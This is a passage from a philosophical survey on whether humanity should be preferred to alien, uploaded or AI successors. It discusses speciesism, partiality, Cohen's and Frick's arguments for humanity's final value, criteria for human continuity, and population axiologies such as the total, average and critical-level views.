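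In Williams's story, people could probably object to the aliens without any loyalty to their own species. The well-meaning aliens plan to alter people's minds without asking them and to erase ways of life that people cherish. Most of us would object if a human empire did this to a smaller nation for equally good reasons, and an impartial person who cares about autonomy can resist the aliens on the same grounds. To test species loyalty on its own, we would need a case in which the aliens take nothing from anyone, such as settling the Earth long after humans had died out from natural causes. Someone who was sorry that the new inhabitants weren't human would then be showing only species loyalty, but Williams's story gives us no reason to share it.

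One of Williams's main reasons for distinguishing speciesism from racism also fails when we compare ourselves with intelligent successors. He argues that other animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks that this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. But Williams limits the point to how things are "here, on this planet, now", and says that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent visitors would have "seriously underestimated the problem". Most of the successors that people argue about are like those visitors. They could ask why humans should come first, and "because you aren't human" would sound to them much as "because he's black" sounds to us.

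### What "human" means

Savulescu thinks species membership is arbitrary because being human is a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and neither is morally significant. He imagines us discovering that half of all people are made of silicon rather than carbon. He says we probably wouldn't be very bothered, so species can't be what we really care about. Grau replies that Savulescu is using the wrong concept. The ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and would still include our silicon neighbours.

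Grau takes this reply partly from Cora Diamond, a philosopher in the tradition of Wittgenstein. Diamond holds that "human being" is not a biological term in moral thought, and that we form the idea partly through how we treat one another. We hold a funeral for a newborn baby but not for a puppy. We don't eat our dead, even when they died naturally and nobody's interests would suffer. Children learn how people differ from animals partly by "sitting at a table where we eat them". On her view, a person with a severe cognitive impairment has a human life to lead, and the lack of speech or reason is a terrible part of that life. We don't need to find some further property in that person to be entitled to care about them as we do.

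McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends the opposing view, which Rachels called moral individualism. On this view, how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. McMahan asks what, apart from biology, a severely impaired human has that his dog lacks, and he can't find an answer in Diamond's work. The dog, too, is mortal and will never reason. He also points out that our concepts may contain our ancestors' mistakes. Many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of other tribes than those of animals, and we now think this was moral blindness. He argues that if people created the difference between humans and animals as Diamond describes, they can also revise it.

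McMahan's objection is strongest where Diamond wants to draw a firm line around all humans. Her view also has an odd result for the distant future. If people made of silicon count as human because they live as we do, then a successor who took up our way of life, with its funerals and shared meals, might count as human too. Loyalty to humanity in this sense gives us no reason to prefer *Homo sapiens* to that successor, though it might give us a reason to prefer either of them to a being whose life was nothing like ours. For people who hold the species wish, the biological meaning of "human" picks out exactly the beings they want but looks as arbitrary as skin colour, while Diamond's meaning is less arbitrary but may let in beings they wanted to exclude. This is less of a problem for people who hold the lineage wish.

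### Persons, and beings that could have been persons

Kagan thinks that most of us hold a view he calls "modal personism", rather than speciesism. McMahan explains the view in *On 'Modal Personism'*. A person, in this sense, is a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. On this view, persons' interests count for more than the equal interests of other beings. Among beings that are not persons, those that could have been persons also count for more than those that couldn't ("modal" means having to do with what is possible). This is supposed to explain why we give more weight to a severely impaired adult than to a dog with a similar mind. The adult would have been a person if her early development had gone differently, whereas the dog never could have been. Kagan says he is not confident this view can be defended.

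In his reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), Singer agrees that the view isn't speciesist but says it isn't new. As he describes it, your interests count for more if you belong to a species whose typical adults are persons. Defenders of natural-law ethics have often said this, and their critics have answered them at length.

McMahan had already used a story about original sin to argue against the claim that an individual's moral standing depends on what is typical of its species. In the story, every human being is born sinful and deserves to go to Hell, except for one woman whom God made without sin. A just God would not send her to Hell for the sinfulness of her kind. If the typical features of a species can't lower an individual's standing, it is hard to see why they should raise it.

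Kagan's own version depends on what an individual could have been, so it needs a different answer. McMahan points out that Kagan's definition leaves out beings that can still become persons. A baby born without cerebral hemispheres gets the higher status because it could have been a person, while a healthy newborn, who will become one, doesn't. McMahan finds this impossible to believe. Kagan could widen the definition, but then a late-term foetus might matter more than a severely impaired adult, and a dog might qualify if scientists found a treatment that slowly made it rational. Lloyd, in *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021), adds that people's intuitions give weaker support for ranking humans above animals than Kagan supposes.

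Even if Kagan can answer these objections, his view favours humanity over only some of the alternatives. It would favour sending people to another planet over sending cattle or bacteria. But on his view a rational, self-conscious alien is a person and counts as much as we do, and so would a machine with the same capacities. Savulescu is willing to go further and treat moral status as a matter of degree, which he admits would give smarter people a stronger right to live. We might then have to rank cleverer successors above ourselves.

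### Humanity as a family

The arguments so far have mostly been about moral status. If human interests counted for more in themselves, everyone would have to give them more weight, including Martians. Partiality requires much less. A father who pulls his own daughter out of a river before he helps another girl need not think her life is worth more. He thinks he has a special reason to save her, just as the other girl's father has a special reason to save his own daughter. Similarly, humans might have no higher status than anyone else and yet owe one another extra consideration. Jaquet notes that philosophers call this view "indexical speciesism", and that Singer's principle would not rule it out if Singer weakened the principle to allow for special duties to one's family.

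In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Nina Panickssery (2025) argues against successionists, people who would welcome an AI that replaced us. Successionists usually complain that their opponents define value so that only biological humans can have it. Panickssery agrees that such a definition would be hard to justify, but she objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind. She likewise prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. On her view, the replacements' qualities, however wonderful, give her no reason to agree with successionists.

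Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement of humans, as long as each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. She compares this to our evolution from ape ancestors. She rejects something more like a world in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks she might even agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant if she could reflect on every step. So her preference is a form of the lineage wish. She makes an exception for the case where human extinction is almost inevitable, when she thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

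She says that biology has hardwired this preference into her. A commenter on the post replied that they were also hardwired to want to hurt anyone who opposed them, and that they worked very hard to set that wish aside. The reply is fair, but it only shows that being hardwired is not enough to justify a preference. On reflection, most people approve of parents' partiality towards their own children and would think less of a parent who had none. It is less clear that they should also approve of partiality towards their own species.

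McMahan doubts that they should. He accepts that some relationships give us special reasons to help people, and he asks which of our relationships sharing a species most resembles. Being someone's parent clearly matters, while being a fellow animal doesn't, and most liberals think that sharing a race is a pernicious basis for loyalty. Unlike parenthood, sharing a species is not a close or personal tie. It isn't like sharing a culture either, since some humans are too impaired to share anyone's values. It is a matter of ancestry, genes or the ability to interbreed, and McMahan concludes that it is most like sharing a race.

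Jaquet's discussion of parents supports the same conclusion. It would seem wrong for a parent to give a biological child's interests more weight than an adopted child's just because of the biological tie. This suggests that the care and responsibility parents have taken on, rather than their genes, justifies their partiality. Two humans who will never meet are genetically related, but neither has taken on care or responsibility for the other.

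A defender of the analogy could say that humans share far more than genes. We have built languages and institutions together, and we have inherited the work of people we never met. This is a better basis for loyalty, but it doesn't include all humans equally, and it includes some animals. McMahan mentions guide dogs, and two dogs that the philosopher George Pitcher and his partner loved as surrogate children. He also worries that if others have a claim on us in proportion to how much of our lives they share, a remote tribe of hunter-gatherers has a weaker claim than our neighbours do. Most people who appeal to our common humanity want to deny this.

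Loyalty to the species might still be useful, in the way that some people think patriotism is, because it encourages us to look after the most vulnerable humans. McMahan rejects this argument because far more animals suffer from being treated as means to our ends than impaired humans benefit from our loyalty. This is a serious objection to how we treat animals now, but it is an objection to there being humans a million years from now only if they still farm animals.

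McMahan's arguments make it doubtful that sharing a species gives us a duty to prefer humans. They give less reason to think it is wrong to be attached to humanity. People are attached to towns and football clubs without owing them anything, and we usually accept that they put some extra effort into these things. Panickssery could reasonably ask us to accept an attachment to humanity in the same way.

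### How far loyalty goes

Giving humans extra weight is different from giving weight only to humans. A father may pay for his daughter's violin lessons instead of giving the money to a stranger, but he may not steal the stranger's kidney if she needs one. He also ought to let her violin get wet if that is the only way to save the stranger from drowning.

Suppose we could add up welfare, and loyalty to our species justified counting each human life twice. We could then prefer a future with ten billion good human lives to one with fifteen billion equally good alien lives, but not to one with thirty billion. Someone who would choose the humans however many aliens there were, and however well they lived, would be giving the aliens no weight at all, which goes beyond giving humans extra weight. Neither Williams nor Grau defends that. Williams thinks sympathy for other animals is part of being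 humane, and Grau says he isn't trying to settle when being human should count, or how much. Until someone settles that, we can't use loyalty to decide which future to choose when the alternatives to humanity would be much better off.

Killing or sterilising Panickssery's family would wrong people who already exist, and a successionist who cares about everyone equally can condemn that too. But if people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last of them died peacefully and left the Earth to beings they had made, it is hard to say whom this would betray. A mother is normally partial to a particular child, and before that child exists she has nobody to favour. We don't think couples who adopt have been disloyal to the biological children they might have had. Many people want grandchildren, and frustrating that wish would be bad for them. But this is a reason to respect what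 living people want, and it would disappear if they stopped wanting it.

Williams's comparison with national loyalty works better here than the comparison with a family. A Basque separatist probably wants there to be Basques in two hundred years, although none of them exist yet, because he is loyal to a people and not just to its present members. Someone could be loyal to humanity in the same way, and so care about humanity itself. If others asked why they should care too, she would have to explain what makes humanity worth keeping, which is a question about its final value that loyalty alone doesn't answer.

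Finally, if we allow ourselves to favour our own species, we have to allow other species to favour theirs. In the comments under her post, Panickssery says that it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, but she expects humans to agree in wanting their own species to exist. McMahan's Martians would have no reason to share that preference. If humans and Martians both wanted to settle the same empty planet, loyalty would give each side a reason to want it but would give a neutral judge no reason to favour either. The two species would need a rule that both could accept, such as sharing the planet or letting whoever arrived first keep it. Humans could still try to win the planet, but loyalty alone wouldn't justify saying that the universe would be better if they did.

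Anyone who prefers humans can ask what she thinks of an alien who prefers aliens just as strongly. If she sees the alien as a rival but respects its motive, she is being partial to her own species. If she thinks the alien is wrong about whose lives matter more, she must believe that human lives are worth more than alien ones, and she needs to give the alien a reason other than that they are human.

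## Whether humanity is worth keeping for its own sake

A person who wants to persuade an alien that humanity should survive could point out that humanity is valuable and already exists. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the existence of a valuable thing gives us a reason to keep it, even when something better could replace it.

### Keeping what exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". He distinguishes this bias from personal attachment. A woman may treasure a piano because her grandmother played it, and other people need not feel the same. She may also value it as the particular fine instrument it is, as a stranger could. Cohen mostly defends this second way of valuing things. He adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material for improvement.

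In one of Cohen's examples, somebody destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains that, for Cohen, a person who does this happily is wrong to care only about beauty and treat the statue as a container for it, so that any other container with as much beauty would do. Ten-dollar bills are replaceable in this way, and nobody mourns one after swapping it for another. On Cohen's view, someone who would happily exchange humanity for slightly better beings is treating humanity as replaceable in the same way.

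The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes it as an amount, Δ. If *x* exists and *y* could replace it, we should make the exchange only if

*V*(*y*) − *V*(*x*) > Δ(*x*)

where *V* is a thing's value before we add the bias. Suppose humanity is worth 100 and the bias in its favour is worth 20. Then successors worth 115 should not replace it, but successors worth 130 should. So Cohen's principle protects humanity from slightly better successors and not from much better ones.

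It also has some odd results, as Bader points out. Suppose people break the rule and replace humanity with the successors worth 115. Now that these successors exist, they too have a bias of 20 in their favour. They should not give way to the beings worth 130, because the gain would be only 15, even though everyone should have preferred those beings at the start. The bias may even reverse our judgment of the exchange. Beforehand, humanity and its bias are worth 120 against the successors' 115, so we should dread the change. Afterwards, the successors and their own bias are worth 135, so we should be glad we made it. Bader suspects that Cohen went wrong by treating the bias as extra value. He thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect.

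Nebel instead objects that we often have no reason to keep valuable things. Nobody needs to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available. Sometimes we should even undo a change. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's old Oxford college, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely have wanted the old college back, but his principle gives us a reason to keep the record label. Similarly, if machines had replaced humanity and somebody then found a store of frozen human embryos, the principle would give us a reason to keep the machines but none to bring back the humans.

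Nebel proposes instead that we have reason to keep a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival would be good *for it*. Survival might be good for the Nazi Party, but the Nazi Party isn't worth caring about. The proposal works best for people. Killing a man to make room for a happier one is bad for the man, and the happier one would have lost nothing by never existing. But because people lose nothing by never existing, the proposal gives us no reason to create future people for their own sakes. It supports human continuity only if survival can be good for humanity itself, and not just for its members. Nebel is willing to say that ending a friendship is bad for the friendship and that bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. He could probably say the same about humanity, though many people will find all three claims strange.

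There may be a simpler explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who want to bring about as much value as possible can explain many cases like Cohen's by counting historical significance as a source of final value. An old cathedral is then worth more than a perfect copy, so preferring it requires no special bias. Humanity also has a long history that newly made beings would lack. An alien could recognise this, though its own species would have a history too. Machines that humans built would already be part of human history, so this explanation gives less reason to prefer us to them than to prefer us to strangers.

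### Frick's argument

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two possible moral reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity has final value. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some things have final value, such as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.
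2. Responding properly to the final value of such a thing includes being disposed to keep it in existence.
3. Humanity has final value too.
4. So responding properly to humanity's value includes being disposed to ensure that it survives.

Step 2 is plausible for most of Frick's examples. If a man said he valued the Great Barrier Reef for its own sake but didn't mind if it disappeared, we would wonder what he meant by "valued". Chalk drawings show that the step has exceptions, though, so it matters what kind of thing humanity is. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the stars will eventually go out, so the alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. Lasting longer makes a cathedral better, but not a symphony. Frick needs humanity to be more like the cathedral, and it probably is, because people keep making and discovering new things, and there is no obvious point at which the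 work is complete.

Handfield thinks the strongest reasons for humanity to continue belong to the people who would otherwise be last. Their projects would stop early, so it would be better for them if others came afterwards. Delaying the end passes this misfortune to a later generation, but it leaves nobody worse off, since that generation would not otherwise have existed. On this account, each generation has a new reason to continue, whether or not humanity has any final value. But that reason depends on what those people happen to care about, and it would disappear if a generation were content to be the last.

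For step 3, Frick points to humanity's capacities. Humans use complex language, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and appreciate art, do science and have a sense of history. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make the stronger claim that humans collectively have *absolute* intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If "absolute" means that nothing can outweigh this value, the claim is hard to believe, because humanity would then be worth continuing even if every future life were wretched. Frick claims much less, since he accepts that other considerations can defeat our reason to preserve humanity, and that very bad lives would defeat it.

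Frick's argument is also meant to avoid a duty to create as many happy people as possible. If we wanted humanity to continue only so that there would be more happy people, it would make no difference when those people lived. Many trillions living at once and then dying out would be as good as the same number living over millions of years. Most people who want humanity to last would not be satisfied with that. Frick argues that we can cherish, protect and savour a thing without wanting more instances of it, just as someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to survive but doesn't need a second one.

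Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that this works. There is only one humanity, so when Frick talks about having more instances, he must mean more humans. If respecting the value of humans doesn't commit us to making more of them, it permits extinction, because everyone now alive will die. She thinks humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. Someone who loves a forest has to replace its trees but doesn't have to plant another forest.

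Frick can accept the forest comparison, and it clarifies his view. We have reason to create some people because humanity can't go on without them, but no reason of this kind to create as many as possible, just as a forester has no reason to cover the whole county with trees. Parents usually want children for reasons other than keeping up the species, so the worry that this view treats children as a means to that end would become serious only if too few people wanted any.

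Humanity's final value gives people who want to settle the galaxy a reason to reduce the risk of extinction, and a self-sufficient colony on another planet might do that. But once humanity was reasonably safe, its final value would give them no reason to fill ten thousand more planets. Anyone who still wanted to do so would have to argue from the good lives people would lead there, or from something else the settlers would achieve.

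### Tigers, small populations and bad lives

Many people think that tigers and coral reefs have final value, so they should accept that there is a reason to preserve these too. Frick's argument alone doesn't show that humanity is worth more. The best reply is that final value comes in degrees and that humanity has more of it, because no other species on Earth has a comparable range of capacities. That seems right if we compare humanity with one species of beetle. It is less clear that humanity is worth more than all other species combined, particularly if variety is also valuable. And intelligent aliens might have all the capacities that Frick mentions.

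A person who wants humanity to survive doesn't have to think that it should come first. She can want tigers and aliens to survive as well, and usually she won't have to choose. When she does, she can conclude from the argument that something would be lost either way, but not how much. Mogensen notes a similar gap in the debate about reducing extinction risk. Even if we are sure that human survival is good, we may need to know *how* good it is before we can decide whether other problems are more urgent.

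Another objection is that a tiny remnant of humanity might be enough. Finneron-Burns imagines that a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves and will never rebuild the population. Humans still exist, but she suspects most of us would ask, "what's the point?" Frick's answer is that humanity's value gives us a reason to keep it flourishing, not merely to keep it going. Two people struggling to find food are not flourishing, and they can't keep up much science or music.

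Frick's answer doesn't help if the remnant does well. Suppose that five thousand people live happily on a large island, with schools, laboratories, an orchestra and no danger of dying out. It would be hard to explain on his view why we should regret that there aren't billions of them. Perhaps five thousand people couldn't sustain all the sciences, and that would be a loss by his standards. Someone who thinks the island falls far short even without such a loss is probably thinking of the people who could have had good lives and won't. That concern may be reasonable, but humanity's final value doesn't explain it.

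Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against every view on which continuing humanity has some value in addition to the welfare of future lives. Frick holds such a view, and Scheffler holds a similar one. So do Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations. Fanciullo compares extinction with two futures. In the first, every life is barely worth living, and he assumes that almost everyone will prefer this to extinction. In the second, every life falls just short of being worth living, and he hopes that even Frick would prefer extinction to this. He then imagines improving the lives in the second future one at a time until it becomes the first.

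Suppose each life is worth either +1 or −1 to the person who lives it. If 499,990 people out of a million have good lives and the other 500,010 have bad ones, the sum is −20. If humanity's final value exceeds 20, we should choose this future over extinction, although the lives in it are bad on balance. Frick could avoid this conclusion by saying that final value counts only when total welfare is positive. Fanciullo thinks any such restriction would be arbitrary, and he concludes that we should care only about the welfare of future lives.

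Frick might accept that preserving humanity is worth a small loss of welfare. We accept such losses for other things with final value, as when a city repairs its cathedral with money that could have cured many headaches. But taxpayers who share the cost of a cathedral usually have lives worth living, whereas the 500,010 people would come into existence with lives that were bad for them. Frick would do better to say that humanity's final value fades gradually as people stop flourishing, as a painting's does when damp spreads across it. This is less arbitrary than a sudden cut-off, but unless the value has faded completely by the time lives become slightly bad overall, it would still justify creating such lives in some futures.

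Fanciullo's argument is therefore a reason not to assign humanity a very large final value, but it doesn't show that the value is zero. When future people would have good lives, their welfare and humanity's final value are both reasons for humanity to continue, so the problem he describes doesn't arise.

### What would have to survive

If humanity is worth keeping, we need to know what would count as losing it. Torres calls extinction *terminal* when our species disappears for good, and *final* when it also leaves no successors. If *Homo sapiens* dies out after building intelligent machines that carry on, the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres calls extinction *normative* when our successors lack something we think they ought to have, such as consciousness.

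Someone who holds the species wish wants to prevent terminal extinction, in which our species dies out. Someone who holds the lineage wish may not be satisfied with avoiding final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no successor, because a successor could replace humanity without continuing it. Philosophers have suggested biological descent, similar minds and a shared culture as ways to tell whether a successor continues humanity.

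Biological descent alone is too weak a test of whether humanity has continued. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens* and still have children, but they have no complex language, art or science. She also discusses a case from Frick in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick says that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

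A criterion based on descent can also be too strict if it requires our descendants to remain the same species. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, considers descendants who evolve into a new species but still speak some of our languages, enjoy our culture and improve our technology. Few people would say we had gone extinct in that case. A broader criterion would count any living organism that descended from *Homo sapiens* and kept certain central traits.

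Sauchelli connects this to an older dispute about what each of us is. *Animalists* think you are a living organism. Supporters of the *psychological approach* think you are a mind or self, which your organism normally sustains. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had moved too, which favours the psychological approach. On that approach, an artificial mind might be one of us if it had whatever is essential to minds like ours. Some supporters think this includes consciousness and that only living tissue can produce it, which would exclude digital minds. Others think anything organised in the right way could be conscious, in which case Sauchelli thinks even superintelligent machines might count as our exceptionally gifted brethren. Sauchelli doubts, though, that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

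An account of what I am doesn't easily extend to what humanity is. My memories may connect me to the person I was yesterday, but a newborn baby has no memories that connect her to anyone, and she is still one of us. So being part of humanity can't require psychological continuity with an earlier human. It must require a similar kind of mind together with some other connection to the humans who came before. If a similar mind were enough, aliens who happened to think and feel as we do would already be part of humanity, and our extinction would be harmless as long as they survived.

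A shared culture could provide the connection. Toby Ord describes humanity as something greater than its members, which cooperation made possible. It survives even though each member dies. He would include any new kind of moral agent we created, and fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. However, culture can't fully explain the connection either. For thousands of years the peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had no contact and shared no institutions, yet all of them were human. A library maintained by unfeeling machines would also preserve much of our culture without preserving humanity.

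The three criteria give different answers about the cases that people argue over most:

| Case | Biological descent | Likeness of mind | Shared culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | Continues while people remain living organisms | Continues from one generation to the next, but may fade over many | Continues if each generation builds on what it inherits |
| Uploaded minds | Ends | Continues if the uploads are conscious and keep our memories and character | Continues if they carry on our ways of life |
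| Machines formed by human culture | Ends | Depends on whether they have experiences like ours | Continues if they take part in our culture and don't merely copy it |

Gradual enhancement has the best claim to count as continuity. After a hundred thousand years the results might seem very strange to us, but we would also seem strange to people who lived a hundred thousand years ago, and we don't say that we replaced them. But the method of enhancement matters to animalists. Sauchelli imagines that the environment deteriorates and people survive by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. An animalist would have to call this extinction, because the original organisms would no longer exist, even if the same minds survived. Most people concerned about human extinction would probably disagree.

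Whether humanity would continue in a new form as uploads depends almost entirely on whether uploads are conscious and whether scanning preserves the person. If scanning doesn't preserve the person, everyone has died and only lifelike copies remain. Sauchelli notes that some transhumanists want to say both that they could survive as uploads and that humanity consists of biological organisms, but these claims are inconsistent.

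Machines formed by human culture are the weakest case of human continuity. A system that learned from our writing and took over after we died would be a successor, but reading someone's books doesn't make you part of their family. The AI researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in such systems was describing human influence, which is less than human survival. The machines would have a better claim if they were conscious, people had raised them as members of a common society, and both had lived and worked together for centuries before the last biological human died. We might then speak of continuity as naturally as we do when a nation absorbs immigrants and adopts some of their customs.

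Finneron-Burns would count both uploads and machines as replacements. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view intelligent life going on without humans is no better than humans simply dying out. She includes bodies because, following Williams, she holds that it matters to us whether humans or robots write symphonies, since we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli replies that we would first need a good enough reason why this kinship *should* matter.

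Cohen's principle may supply part of the reason. Human life in bodies that are born, eat, touch one another and grow old already exists and is valuable, so we could have reason to keep it even if we don't think it better than every alternative. Conscious uploads could still be part of humanity. A people may likewise live on and prosper in another language after losing their own, though the lost language was worth keeping.

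## What population ethics says about who should exist

Population ethics asks whether it is a loss when people who could have had good lives never exist, and how large a loss it is. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought it could be by far the greatest loss of all. He compared three outcomes, which Schubert and his colleagues later adapted for their survey:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
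3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Most people think the difference between the first two is bigger, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was very much bigger. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the larger one would kill only another 80 million. But those 80 million could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion, so their deaths could prevent nearly all of human history.

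He thought this loss so large because it would include the happiness of all the people who would have lived, and because the greatest achievements in science, art and moral progress may still be to come. Mogensen doubts the second reason, because adding achievements doesn't always make a record greater. Francis Ford Coppola's career might look more impressive if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*, and the same could be true of humanity's record. Still, few of us wish that someone had stopped Coppola from making his later films, so Mogensen's point is more relevant to greatness than to whether the future is worth having.

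Neither reason is specific to *Homo sapiens*. If the loss consists of happiness and discovery, some other species might supply them. The loss would be smaller if other civilisations were going to fill the universe anyway.

### Adding up lives

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings, or different beings, exist. Suppose an outcome contains *n* beings, and write *w*₁ for the lifetime welfare of the first, *w*₂ for that of the second, and so on. Lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are not. Three simple theories score the outcome as follows:

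- The total view: *S* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ
- The average view: *S* / *n*
- The critical-level view: (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*) = *S* − *cn*

The critical level, *c*, is the welfare at which adding one more being makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If *c* is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view, but its supporters usually set *c* above zero.

Now compare two futures. Future A contains 10 billion beings with long, rich lives at welfare 80. Future C contains 1,000 billion beings with modest but pleasant lives at welfare 10. If we ignore everyone who lived earlier and set the critical level at 20, the scores are:

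| Theory | Future A | Future C | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 800 billion | 10,000 billion | C |
| Average view | 80 | 10 | A |
| Critical level of 20 | 600 billion | −10,000 billion | A |

On the critical-level view, each being in A adds 60 to the score and each being in C subtracts 10. An empty future scores zero, so extinction ranks above C, even though everyone in C has a life worth living.

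The formulas in these three theories contain no term for species, so the scores don't depend on which species lives in A or C. If the beings in A are human and those in C are contented grazing animals, the animals' future is better on the total view and the humans' future is better on the other two. If the humans live in C instead and some other species enjoys the rich lives in A, the humans' future is better on the total view and worse on the other two. Nobody could accuse a person who relied on one of these formulas of speciesism, but she couldn't promise that the future she preferred would include any humans.

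Species can still matter indirectly. Mogensen mentions autonomy, artistic creativity and scientific understanding as goods that most or all other animals lack. If these make a life go better, human lives will have higher values of *w*, but so will the lives of any successor that has the same goods.

One variant of the critical-level view does mention species. According to Mogensen, the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson want a positive critical level in order to give weight to long, unified lives. They therefore lower it for species with less sense of past and future, and set it at zero for species that live only in the present. Suppose it is 20 for humans and zero for ants, and imagine some improbably happy ants. If the humans are in A and the ants in C, the humans score 600 billion and the ants 10,000 billion. If they swap, the ants score 800 billion and the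 humans −10,000 billion. The ants win both times, so anyone hoping for a principled way to favour humans will have to look elsewhere. (Group prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to worse-off groups, also needs to know who belongs to which group.)

### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, a larger population can make up for almost any loss in quality of life. If the welfare in C were lowered from 10 to 0.1, so that each life was barely worth living, C would still be better than A if it contained more than 8,000 billion such lives. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. He imagined the larger population living on muzak and potatoes, never suffering but never enjoying much else.

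A few ordinary judgments lead in the same direction as the total view. Suppose 10 billion people live at welfare 80, and another 10 billion live at welfare 30 on a continent the first group has never heard of. The second group have lives worth living and harm nobody, so it is hard to believe that the world would be better if they had never existed. If natural changes then gradually bring everyone to 60, the worse-off half gain 30 each and the better-off half lose only 20, so this looks like an improvement. It seems to follow that a world of 20 billion people at 60 is no worse than a world with only the first 10 billion at 80, which many people will want to deny. Parfit called this conflict the Mere Addition Paradox.

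After seven rounds, there could be 1,280 billion people at welfare 10, slightly more than the population of C. To stop the process, we must say either that the extra people make the world worse, or that a gain to the worse-off doesn't justify a smaller loss to the best-off. Parfit found both hard to accept. He thought that someone who says only that the extra people don't make things worse is not yet forced to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but someone who says they make things better is, unless she thinks the best-off matter most.

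Another response is to keep the total view but change what it adds up. On what Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, each life has two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and another for ordinary pleasures. We total each score separately and compare pleasures only if the higher goods are tied. If the lives in A contain higher goods and those in C don't, A is better however many beings C contains. But on the simplest version, a single being who once had a slight insight into geometry would also be better than C, however large C is. Nebel has proposed a version in which higher goods take priority only when the difference in them is large enough. This is more believable, but we still have to decide how large that difference must be.

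### Averages and critical levels

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but faces other objections. If the French were the happiest people on Earth, the view implies that it would be better if no other nation had ever existed, provided that the French were still as happy. Parfit also imagined a world, Hell Three, in which most people suffer so badly that their lives are much worse than nothing. Tyrants promise that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, having the children would make the world better. Most philosophers find this absurd, but other people may not. Mogensen and his colleagues found that when people compared concrete examples, they tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average.

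The average view also depends on lives that are already over. The table ignored them, but someone who holds the view has no good reason to. Suppose that *N* earlier beings had an average welfare of *b*. If we add *n* beings at welfare *w*, the average changes by

*n*(*w* − *b*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is far larger than *n*, the result is almost proportional to *n*(*w* − *b*), so the average view behaves like a critical-level view with the critical level at *b*. Mogensen credits this result to Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas. Most of the beings that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals. If their average welfare was zero, A scores 800 billion and C scores 10,000 billion, as on the total view. A scores higher than C only if the average was above about 9.3. So using the average view to choose between A and C requires knowing how well off wild animals were in the past.

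If average welfare were negative, it would be good to add lives that weren't worth living, as long as they were less bad than the average. We could exclude dinosaurs from the average by counting only humans, but then the formula would contain a term for species after all.

The critical-level view can be applied without knowing history, but it can favour misery over modest happiness. A future containing 1 billion beings in torment, at welfare −50, scores −70 billion, while C scores −10,000 billion, so the view ranks the torment above C. Mogensen adds that a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would probably be above the welfare of most animals. The view would then imply that the world would be better without nearly all of them, even if they enjoyed their lives. A society of uploaded minds could score badly for a similar reason. The economist Robin Hanson expects that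 such minds would often copy themselves for an hour's work and then end the copies. If each copy counts as a separate being, its life is probably too short to reach the critical level.

### What Arrhenius proved

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that these difficulties are not just signs that nobody has found the right formula yet. Each of his impossibility theorems takes a few conditions that seem hard to deny and proves that no population axiology can satisfy them all. One of the simplest theorems uses conditions roughly like these:

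1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. A large enough increase in numbers can make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare.
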